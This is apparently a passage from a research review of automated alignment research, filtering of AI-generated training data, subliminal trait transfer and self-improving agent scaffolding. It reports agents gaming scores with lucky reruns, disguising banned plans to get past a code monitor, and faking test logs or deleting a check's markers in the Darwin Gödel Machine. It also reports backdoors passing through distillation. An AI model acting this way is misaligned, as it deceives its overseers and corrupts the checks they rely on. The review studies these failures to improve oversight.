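How far the agents outperformed people in the August study depends heavily on which results are compared. Anthropic's announcement says agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the 85% is an average of the winners from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. The agents' best method in the main run closed 82% of the gap, so the best human idea must have closed about 68%.

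Running one agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. The lower cost makes it practical to search much more widely, but it also increases the selection pressure on the filter.

### Attempts to cheat

After each run, a monitor running Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases. Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating attempts, including failed ones, in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), or about four for each fault.

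In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent resubmitted essentially the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the monitor that approved the code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method.

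The true rate of cheating may be higher than the measured rate. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning. A model that concealed its intentions better could cheat more and still have a lower measured rate. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, which also made the final decision on suspicious cases. The researchers do not report testing the monitor on planted examples of cheating, which would show how many it misses.

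### What the two studies show about filters

The August methods passed broader independent checks than the April ones, but the model and the task changed along with the filter. Claude Opus 4.8 may be a better researcher than Opus 4.6, and methods for reducing sycophancy may transfer between models more easily than methods for weak-to-strong supervision. April's report also gives no overall cheating rate to compare with August's 2.4%.

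In April, agents chose each prediction and saw how the score changed, so they could recover the labels. In August, they submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, which blocks that method however capable the agent is. But both filters let agents benefit from repeated noisy scoring. In April, agents selected lucky random seeds, and in August, lucky reruns made up two-thirds of the detected exploit attempts. Scoring the leading models again on fresh questions would remove much of this benefit.

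The best April method had PGRs of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.47 on the three datasets, so August's scoring rule would give it their geometric mean, 0.75. The method that made the student worse on coding would score zero, so the rule would have exposed its weakness before anyone tried to use it elsewhere. However, the mathematics and coding datasets would no longer have been independent checks. Agents had already found shortcuts in both, and adding a benchmark helps only if improving the score honestly is easier than exploiting the benchmark.

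In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training, whereas April's production test had transferred a finished method. Sonnet could propose only training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for work on production models, but the agent was optimising its score on that audit, so the audit was no longer an independent check. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

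*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimisation concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues consider their setting safer because benchmarks, rather than open-ended human judgment, determine whether a method works. But optimisation can also concentrate mistakes among those that benchmarks miss. The losses in instruction-following were just small enough to pass the capability check, and the highest-scoring models in the larger runs refused too many harmless requests. The researchers caught the refusals because they had expected them and added a check, but no check would have covered a side effect that nobody expected.

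The best way to find out which parts of the August filter matter would be to remove one part at a time while keeping the model and task fixed. Chen and colleagues did this for the benchmarks, and separately for the agents' shared forum, literature review and internet access, but not for the code monitor, the frozen papers or the capability check. Auditing the winner from each version would show how much protection each part adds and whether the quicker checks are enough. This matters because each additional check slows testing and could reject a good method.

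## AI-written training data that passes a filter

Language models write much of the data that developers use to train later models, including worked solutions, conversations and tasks for agents. Once a model has learned from a bad example, developers cannot remove the example's influence as easily as they can revert a bad code change. They therefore generate more data than they need and train only on what passes a filter.

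### How developers filter generated data

When questions have known answers, a model can write several solutions to each, and a program can filter them by simply comparing their final answers with the known ones. Developers then fine-tune a model on the solutions that match. Filtering this way usually helps. In a test with a model that handles both text and images, *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) reports a 23% success rate on the hardest problems after training on filtered data and 16% after training on unfiltered data.

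Agent tasks need a more elaborate check. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verified task and has a model extend its solution, then rewrite the instructions and tests to match. If the new task works in a fresh sandbox, it joins the training data and becomes a starting point for longer tasks. Reinforcement learning on this data raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by a fifth, to 49.4%. The benchmark was an independent check, so the gain is good evidence that the filter let through useful tasks.

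Without an answer key, developers filter by preference. The image generator Midjourney shows users four images at a time, and the dataset JourneyDB collects the ones they choose to enlarge. Other datasets contain generated images that a reward model selected. For text, an AI judge can score each answer or pick the better of two.

### What repeated selection optimises

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when each generation of a model trains only on the preferred outputs of the previous one. In each choice, someone sees K samples and picks one, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward, a measure of how much the chooser likes it. Let p(x) be item x's share of the current model's output. As K grows, its share in the next generation approaches

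p(x) × e^r(x) / (the average of e^r over the current output).

The denominator is the same for every item, so each round multiplies the odds of one item against another by e raised to the difference in their rewards.

Suppose showy items have a reward 0.5 higher than plain ones and start at 10% of the data, or odds of 1 to 9. Five rounds multiply the odds by e^2.5, about 12.2, which brings showy items to 58%. With fewer samples per choice, their share grows more slowly.

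| Samples per choice | Showy share after five rounds | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 26% | 53% |
| Four | 40% | 82% |
| Very many | 58% | 94% |

A difference of 0.5 is a mild preference. Someone choosing between a showy item and a plain one would pick the showy one 62% of the time.

Developers train the model only on approved examples, but the result is the same as if they had trained it directly on the reward. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with many samples per choice, t rounds of filtering and training are equivalent to RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the original model. Ten rounds therefore apply much more selection pressure than one, even if the filter judges each item only once.

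Over many rounds, the model converges on the highest-rated items that the first generation could produce. This eliminates errors if the reward tracks correctness, but if the reward tracks showiness, it eliminates plain items, including correct ones.

The theorem assumes that each generation reproduces the distribution of its training data exactly, that rewards are bounded and never change, and that choices follow the e^r rule. Ferbach and colleagues also tested the idea on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they rewarded images that a classifier recognised as planes, planes came to dominate the generator's output. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. This reward was not meant to favour any class, but the classes' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about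 some classes than others.

People's tastes also change with what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users' preferences drift towards the generative model's output. Under this assumption, any item can come to dominate if it starts with a large enough lead in both the output and users' preferences, so the final result may reflect a chance early lead more than what users originally wanted.

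Mixing in real data limits the drift. In the example with very many samples, where 10% of items in the original source are showy, the showy share would settle at 19% if half of each round's data came from that source and at 78% if only a tenth did. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if selected items make up less than 1/K of the mix, or less than a quarter when users choose among four samples. In their CIFAR-10 test, a third of the data was selected, and the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose. Real data protects less well against sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of it did not offset malicious choices.

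### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

A filter that compares only final answers will approve a solution that reaches the right answer by a guess or an invalid step. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review correct-answer solutions from three other models and found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. The true share may be lower, because many of the AI judges the paper tested on this task flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

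The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions that contained flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. The check for correct answers therefore selected neither for nor against flawed reasoning among those solutions.

Data with more faulty reasoning can still train a better model. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared solutions from a 9-billion-parameter model with those from a 27-billion-parameter one. With the same amount of computing, the smaller model could write three times as many. On the MATH competition problems, its data covered 6% to 11% more problems and had about twice as many distinct correct solutions per problem, but the rate of faulty reasoning was 7% higher. A third model scored about 6% better,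 in relative terms, after training on the smaller model's data than after training on the larger model's.

People checked only 50 solutions from each model, so chance could explain the difference in faulty reasoning, though an AI rater found a similar trend in samples of 500. The comparison also changed the amount and variety of data, not just its quality. It shows that variety can outweigh some faulty reasoning, which may still do harm.

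Ding and colleagues found that flawed solutions, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, help a model early in training but limit its improvement later. Their remedy gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed one 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training favours solutions with above-average rewards, so it encourages flawed solutions while most attempts fail and the average is below zero. Once most attempts succeed, the average rises above zero and training discourages them. With this change, the share of flawed solutions fell, and scores on two mathematics competitions and a set of science questions were higher at nearly every stage of training. The method needs a second filter, a small model trained to find the first faulty step in a solution.

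### Judges that favour formatting and length

AI judges often reward presentation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%.

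The curation theorem gives an idea of what such a preference could do in data selection, although the study measured judging. Suppose formatted answers start at 10% of the data and each choice is between two answers that are otherwise equally good. After five rounds, formatted answers would make up 18% of the data if choices followed the annotators' preference, and between 47% and 93% if they followed the judges'. A developer might not mind the formatting, but confident wording would spread just as fast if the judges preferred it as strongly.

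*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judges it compared preferred longer responses. It warns that choosing a judge by its overall agreement with people can hide such differences. Measuring agreement on the cases used to tune a judge can also overstate it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

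A judge's accuracy can also fall as the data changes. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images tended to pick the more informative answer, even when it was wrong. They were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, but did only slightly better than guessing when it was wrong in half. If a generator learns to write informative wrong answers, such cases become more common, and a judge that tested well beforehand may become nearly useless.

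A stronger judge can be harder to exploit. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge learned to write excessively long replies and repeat earlier parts of the conversation. Adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. All these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the model had not trained against that judge and so had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

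### Traits that pass through clean data

A dataset can change a model's behaviour even if no single item in it is bad. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes their design. Researchers start with a teacher model that has a trait, for example because they have told it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then does an unrelated task, such as continuing lists of random numbers, and a filter removes any reply that shows a sign of the trait. A student trains on what remains, and a control student trains on lists from a model without the trait. Researchers then ask both students for their favourite animal.

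The student often picks the teacher's favourite. Cloud and colleagues also found that traits passed through computer code and written reasoning, and that the traits passed on could include misaligned behaviour as well as a love of owls. When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B and added politicians, the control student named Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. They also trained a classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists, and it did barely better than chance, so a stricter filter of that kind would have had almost nothing to detect.

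The effect is much weaker, or absent, when teacher and student come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models for cats, dogs and tigers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, and a Llama student in a few percent, up from zero. One proposed explanation is that making one word or number more likely in a model also makes certain unrelated ones more likely. Those links would differ between base models, so Qwen's numbers would not make cats more likely in a Llama student. Traits seem to transfer between model families more easily through ordinary prose. When a developer trains a model on its own filtered output, teacher and student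 always share a base model.

Later work also found limits when the teacher and student share a base model. The same replication found a smaller effect in Gemma than in Qwen and almost none in Ministral, and for some animals, a teacher's preference made its students less likely to choose that animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. In its experiments, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and vanished when the whole model was trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's own. These conditions make accidental transfer less likely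 in many real pipelines, but a safety test could miss a trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training.

Other experiments suggest a broader risk. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference passed through faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicted it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and a tendency to hack in agent tasks also transferred, though both transfers depended on the exact set-up. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that seven traits mostly faded or held steady over several generations of teachers and students. The showy items, by contrast, grew because the filter preferred them in every round.

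The filter itself can introduce a trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge could pass on its preference just by choosing between pairs of answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had judges with a favourite animal score a student's own lists of numbers or made-up syllables. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preferences shifted measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. A fairly typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the student's actual choice of animal hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another model family. They also found that judges preferring undesirable styles, such as rudeness, could influence the student's answers.

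Because the trait is not visible in any single item, a developer has to look for it in the teacher or the finished student. Another option is the method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which identified and blocked transferred traits without harming task performance. It was tested on animal preferences, which are easier to check for than a tendency to cheat.

### When an imperfect verifier is enough

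Training on a model's unfiltered output can produce a worse model than the one that wrote it, a problem known as *model collapse*. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a filter must be to prevent this. In their theoretical case, a generator labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. The filter keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on what remains becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

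p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it.

The condition is the same as requiring precision above 50%. For the filter in the earlier examples, ψ/φ is 0.20/0.95, so p* is 83%. The filter could therefore be good enough for data in which 70% of labels are wrong, even though a third of the labels it approves would still be wrong. If a third of approved code changes were bad, they could ruin a program, but a model that learns from many examples can average out scattered errors.

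That works only if the filter's errors are not systematic. If a filter is right about most examples but wrong about nearly every example of one kind, a flexible model can learn to get that kind wrong. A possible sign of this problem appears in Feng and colleagues' simulations, where training on about 10,000 examples approved by a weak filter gave better results than training on more.

Another model, trained to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra, got 20% of answers right to within 1%. New models trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse, while a perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. Imperfect filters broke even at a p* of about 0.65, which means keeping every correct answer and roughly 54% of the wrong ones. Precision at that point is about 32%, compared with 50% in the theorem, probably because wrong eigenvalues are scattered,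 while each example in a two-class problem has only one possible wrong label.

A model that generated better text was not always better at filtering it. For news summaries written by Llama-2, selection by a stronger Llama-3 model worked no better than random selection, while selection by Llama-2 itself produced an improved model. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 selected summaries that were easy for it to learn from. Developers can choose a filter more safely by measuring φ and ψ on a small labelled sample before training than by relying on the model's size or reputation.

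These results cover one round of filtering. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated rounds in linear regression, where a verifier has an estimate of the true parameters and rejects data that does not fit it. Early rounds usually help if the verifier's bias is small, because filtering removes random errors. But in the long run the model converges on the verifier's estimate, including its errors, and a stricter verifier only makes it converge sooner. This agrees with Ferbach and colleagues' theorem.

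Training a model on its own filtered output can still improve it a lot. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then on 40 rounds of its own filtered output. Its error score (lower is better) reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. The verifier used for filtering had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so the filtering gave the generator information that it lacked. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

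Language models can also improve over several rounds. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model through nine generations, using a method that keeps generated text about as varied as human writing. Scores rose on every benchmark in every generation, but the gains gradually shrank. Yi and colleagues' theory predicts this levelling off for a good but imperfect filter, though the small model may also have been near its limit. Nine generations are too few to rule out a later decline.

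## Changes to agent scaffolding and production ranking models

An agent consists of a language model and its *scaffolding*, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Some agents can rewrite their own scaffolding, and a developer can then test the new version on fresh tasks. Companies that run recommendation or advertising systems have an even better independent check. Their ranking models predict what each user will respond to, and the companies can try a changed model on some users and compare the results with the old model's.

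### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files, and they kept its underlying model the same throughout. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from a growing archive examined its own benchmark logs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then attempted 10 benchmark tasks and, if it did well enough, more tasks. The archive kept every version that still worked and could edit code, but the system usually chose high-scoring versions as starting points for further changes.

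The best version scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The search used these scores to pick the best version, so some of the gain was probably luck. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best versions on all of Polyglot, the scores were 14.2% and 30.7%. That gain of 16.5 points is about two-thirds of the 24-point gain on the 50 tasks.

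The changes also helped on tasks from a different benchmark. The version developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The version developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original, a difference that could be chance if the test used 200 tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the underlying model, the agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench with the new scaffolding and 19.0% with the old. Many of the changes, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, should help any coding agent.

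Two of the best version's ancestors scored lower than the versions they came from. A filter that accepted only improvements would have rejected both, though the search might have found another route. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* also found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. It estimates that potential from the scores of the agent's descendants.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the organisations behind the project, describes a less successful experiment. An agent had sometimes faked logs of tests it never ran, so the researchers built a check for this and asked the system to improve its score. The system often proposed real fixes, but in some cases it removed the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction not to. One such version earned a perfect score. The researchers caught this because the archive recorded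 every change. Testing on new tasks would not have exposed the problem, because the check would not have worked on those either.

### A strict rule for adopting changes

An edit that helps an agent solve tasks it used to fail may also make it fail tasks it used to solve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out when such an edit is safe to adopt ("harness" is another word for scaffolding). Let G be the gain from previously failed tasks, as a share of all tasks. Let S be the share of tasks the agent already solved, and D the average size of the change in its success rate on those tasks, whether up or down. The overall gain is at least G − S × D.

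They tested these ideas with GPT-5.4 mini on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. The agent generated edits in three ways: independently, by revising them after seeing how its code ran, and by revising them after also learning which answers were correct. Each method produced 96 edits in 24 pools of four. The target was a G of at least 5 percentage points and a D of at most 50. The filter tested each edit on 48 tasks. As an independent check, they later ran the original agent and every working edit three times on 56 other tasks from the same context (one of four groups of tasks).

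In this audit, 37, 25 and 33 of the 96 edits from each method met the target, for a total of 95 out of 288. The filter had approved only two edits, both from the first method, and the agent adopted both. Both met the target in the audit, but two is a very small sample. Two edits chosen at random from the first method's 96 would both have met it about 15% of the time.

The filter rejected so many edits because it required strong evidence. It calculated a confidence interval for the share of tasks that an edit newly solved, and approved the edit only if the lower end reached 5%. A similar interval for losses had to stay below 50%. The intervals were wide because the filter used only 48 tasks and divided its 5% error allowance among twelve measurements. An edit therefore had to newly solve at least 9 of the 48 tasks, or 19%, to meet the first requirement. If the original agent had solved 15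 tasks, an edit that failed two of those would not meet the second.

One rejected edit newly solved 7 of the 48 tasks, and the lower bound of its interval was 3.8%. In the audit, the edited agent succeeded in 89 of 168 runs, compared with 56 for the original agent. Cai and colleagues calculated with 95% confidence that the edit improved overall performance on those tasks by at least 5.5 points, so this was a false rejection.

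It is less clear how many of the other 92 rejected edits that met the target were good. Some probably met it by luck, and meeting it does not guarantee an improvement. The original agent had solved 30% of the audit tasks in the context where the false rejection occurred, so an edit with a G of 5 points and a D of 50 could lower overall performance by as much as 10 points.

The filter had good reason to be strict. When the researchers reran the original agent in that context, it succeeded in about 10% of runs on tasks it had previously failed. An edit with no effect would therefore appear to newly solve about 7% of all tasks, already above the 5% target. The table shows how often different edits would pass the first part of the rule if results on different tasks were independent. The first rule in the table requires an edit to newly solve more than 5% of the tasks, with no allowance for chance.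 The other two apply the strict rule to 48 tasks and to 200.

| Share of tasks newly solved, on average | At least 3 of 48 | At least 9 of 48 | At least 21 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (edit with no effect) | 68% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 12% (gain of five points) | 94% | 12% | 77% |
| 20% | over 99% | 64% | over 99% |

If a third of edits bring a five-point gain and the rest have no effect, the loose rule approves 31 good edits and 45 useless ones for every hundred proposed, a precision of 41%. The strict rule with 48 tasks has a precision of 90% but approves only 4 good edits. With 200 tasks, it approves 26 good edits, and its precision is still 89%. Running more test tasks therefore lets a developer avoid most of the false rejections without approving many more useless edits.

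Cai and colleagues also analyse a rule that guarantees an overall gain with high probability, and show that it becomes harder to satisfy as the agent improves. If an agent solves 90% of tasks and the rule allows a 10-point change in success on those tasks, it has to allow for an overall loss of up to 9 points. Only 10 points remain to be gained, so the rule rejects almost every edit. They suggest using each edit's measured losses instead of the full allowance. The number of test runs needed in the worst case still grows as the agent improves, at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap.

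*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used a much looser rule, and it worked well. While a coding agent went through reinforcement learning, another model proposed new tools and automatic reminders for it. The system kept a proposal if it raised the success rate or the share of attempts usable for training without lowering the other, and did not test for statistical significance. On three benchmarks that shared no tasks with the training, the final agent averaged 44.9%, compared with 38.3% for an agent that had the same kind of written guidance in training but kept its original scaffolding. The rule may have accepted some useless changes. But the first proposal alone raised the success rate by 13.7% in relative terms, and a loose rule makes fewer mistakes when good changes have large effects.

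### Ranking models at Meta and in AgentX

Two reports describe agents that improve companies' ranking models. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara et al., 2026) covers Meta's advertising models. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes AgentX-Model, which works on recommendation models. In both systems, agents test changes offline, on recorded data, and people control which ones go further. Neither report follows its proposals all the way from idea to live test.

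| Stage | A-MLE | AgentX-Model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals made | No count given | 886 attempts in 10 days, of which 262 went on to testing |
| Won offline | Gains on a majority of models, no count of proposals | 560 of 636 experiments in about 25 days |
| Passed human review | Broad ranges only | No count given |
| Held up in live tests | No results given | Five successes, total number of tests not given |

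At Meta, the agent's best result cut one experimental model's prediction error by 2.56%. Gao and colleagues say the agent's proposals passed human review at a much higher rate than the baseline, but they give neither rate. Their counts by technique are also vague. The agent tried one kind of pretraining on at least eight models, for example, and its proposals passed review for most of them. Reviewers praised the agent's statistical analysis and clear documentation of negative results. Good statistics are a better reason to trust a proposal than clear documentation, but without live results, nobody outside Meta can tell how well the reviewers chose. Gao and colleagues also report that the agent sometimes promoted a candidate after a single training run, and that updates to the baseline model sometimes erased its gains.

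AgentX-Model won in 560 of 636 offline experiments (88%), but Yang and colleagues warn against reading this figure as a success rate. Many experiments began with a model that an earlier experiment had already improved, so they could beat the company's baseline without improving the model further. In the longest-running setting, only 12 of 197 experiments with complete records beat every earlier model in their line of development.

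Some of the offline gains may be noise. The offline score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. In one of the four settings, repeated runs of the same code varied with a standard deviation of 0.0011, and the best of 47 experiments beat the baseline by 0.0018. If all 47 models had been only as good as the baseline, noise alone would have put the highest score about 0.0024 above it on average, so the 0.0018 gain is weak evidence of improvement. In the largest setting, noise alone would put the best of 527 experiments about 0.007 above the baseline. The actual gain was 0.024, so at least some of those models really were better offline.

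The five live results are impressive, including increases of 15–20% in advertising spending in a target segment and 0.3–0.8% in viewing time, the latter with a model that needed about 10% less computation. Yang and colleagues took them from the five latest "Launch Reviews" and do not report margins of error or how many other changes failed in live tests. The reviews come from different business settings and highlight different measures. This is reasonable if each team chose its measure in advance, but choosing after seeing the results would make the gains look larger than they are.

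One new model won offline by raising AUC by 0.0053, but when it went live, it predicted more responses than users gave. AUC does not measure this fault because it depends only on how a model orders examples, so it stays the same if every prediction is too high by the same factor. After a later repair, two healthy training runs kept only about a third of the original AUC gain, and this remaining gain is less than one standard deviation of the variation between runs.

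### Why live winners look better than they are

A live test measures what a company cares about more directly than an offline score does, but its results are still noisy. If the company launches only the winners, their measured gains will be too high on average, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a company runs 100 live tests of changes whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3%. Each test has a standard error of 0.5%, and the company launches every change with a statistically significant gain, which means a measured gain of about 1% or more. It will launch about five changes, with measured gains averaging 1.2% and true gains averaging 0.3%. The measured gains will add up to about 5.7%, when the true total is about 1.5%.

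Agents can make this worse by producing more changes to test. If the company runs 1,000 tests with the same total number of users, and each user takes part in only one test, every test has a tenth as many users and about three times the standard error. The company then launches about 27 changes with an average measured gain of 3.7% and an average true gain of 0.13%. The extra tests are still useful, because the total true gain rises to about 3.5%, but the measured gains are now nearly thirty times the true gains instead of four times. *AgentX* (2026), an earlier report on the same project, says that agents increased both the number of experiments and the "cumulative online gain" about tenfold over three weeks. If that cumulative gain is the sum of the measured gains from winning tests, it is probably too high.

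Testing each launched change again on new users removes this bias. The company can also keep a small group of users on the old system for several months and compare them with everyone else to measure the combined effect of all the launches.

Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, give a real example of an apparent gain that was partly noise. AskALCF answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. It often asked users a follow-up question when it already had enough information to answer. In an offline test with one language model, it did this in 145 of 288 cases. A new prompt reduced this to 101, but rerunning the old prompt gave 128, so 17 of the apparent reduction of 44 did not come from the new prompt. With a second model, the old prompt gave 69 and then 68, and the new prompt gave 37. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare a change with a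 fresh run of the old version, not with the run in which they found the problem.

### Rules fixed before the proposal

AskALCF also has a diagnostic program that works out which part of the system caused a bad answer. Before testing a change to this program, a reviewer names the cases the change should improve and a control set that should stay the same. The team accepts the change only if both predictions hold. This prevents anyone from choosing favourable cases after seeing the results.

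The team accepted three changes and rejected nine. The program's agreement with human experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 cases. Among the 52 of those cases that nobody had used to design or choose the changes, agreement rose from 35 to 40. The second accepted change added only two of those five cases, and the third added only one. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning altered 9 to 11 of 171 decisions, so increases that small could be noise.

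The test of the new prompt checked for harm as well as improvement, and found both. The prompt reduced unnecessary questions but also made AskALCF more likely to answer when it should have asked for missing information. Such cases rose from 4 to 9 with one model and from 17 to 24 with the other. A filter that counted only the follow-up questions would have missed this harm and approved the prompt. Because people proposed the changes, the study does not show how well the method would work against an agent that had learned to exploit it.

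Amazon's Plumbline, a system for finding errors in the software that trains language models, gives an agent more freedom but no control over the rules for passing a check (Wen, Wang et al., 2026). The agent chooses which checks to run and in what order, and looks for the causes of failures. The rules stay fixed within each version of the system, and new checks enter only the next version, after a person has accepted them. A person approves the agent's plan, a second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person then confirms the finding. A check that cannot complete its comparison never counts as a pass. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, by contrast, the agent could edit code that the check relied on.

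Plumbline found 61 problems in three training frameworks, and 32 produced no visible failure. At least 16 of those 32 occurred in runs that had passed the system's own check for stable training. In one case, the software loaded some of a model's weights in the wrong arrangement. The model's training loss, a measure of prediction error, started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell as it would in a healthy run. Developers who approved training code because the loss was falling would have missed this error.

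Fixed rules can still be too strict or too loose. Cai and colleagues also set their target in advance, and their filter rejected at least one good edit. One of Plumbline's checks compares a training step with a trusted version and fails the step if the difference is more than four times the normal noise. In tests of this limit, runs with no known fault reached 3.44 times the noise, so a slightly lower limit would have rejected correct code. The mildest known fault that failed the check measured 4.35, so a slightly higher limit would have let it through.
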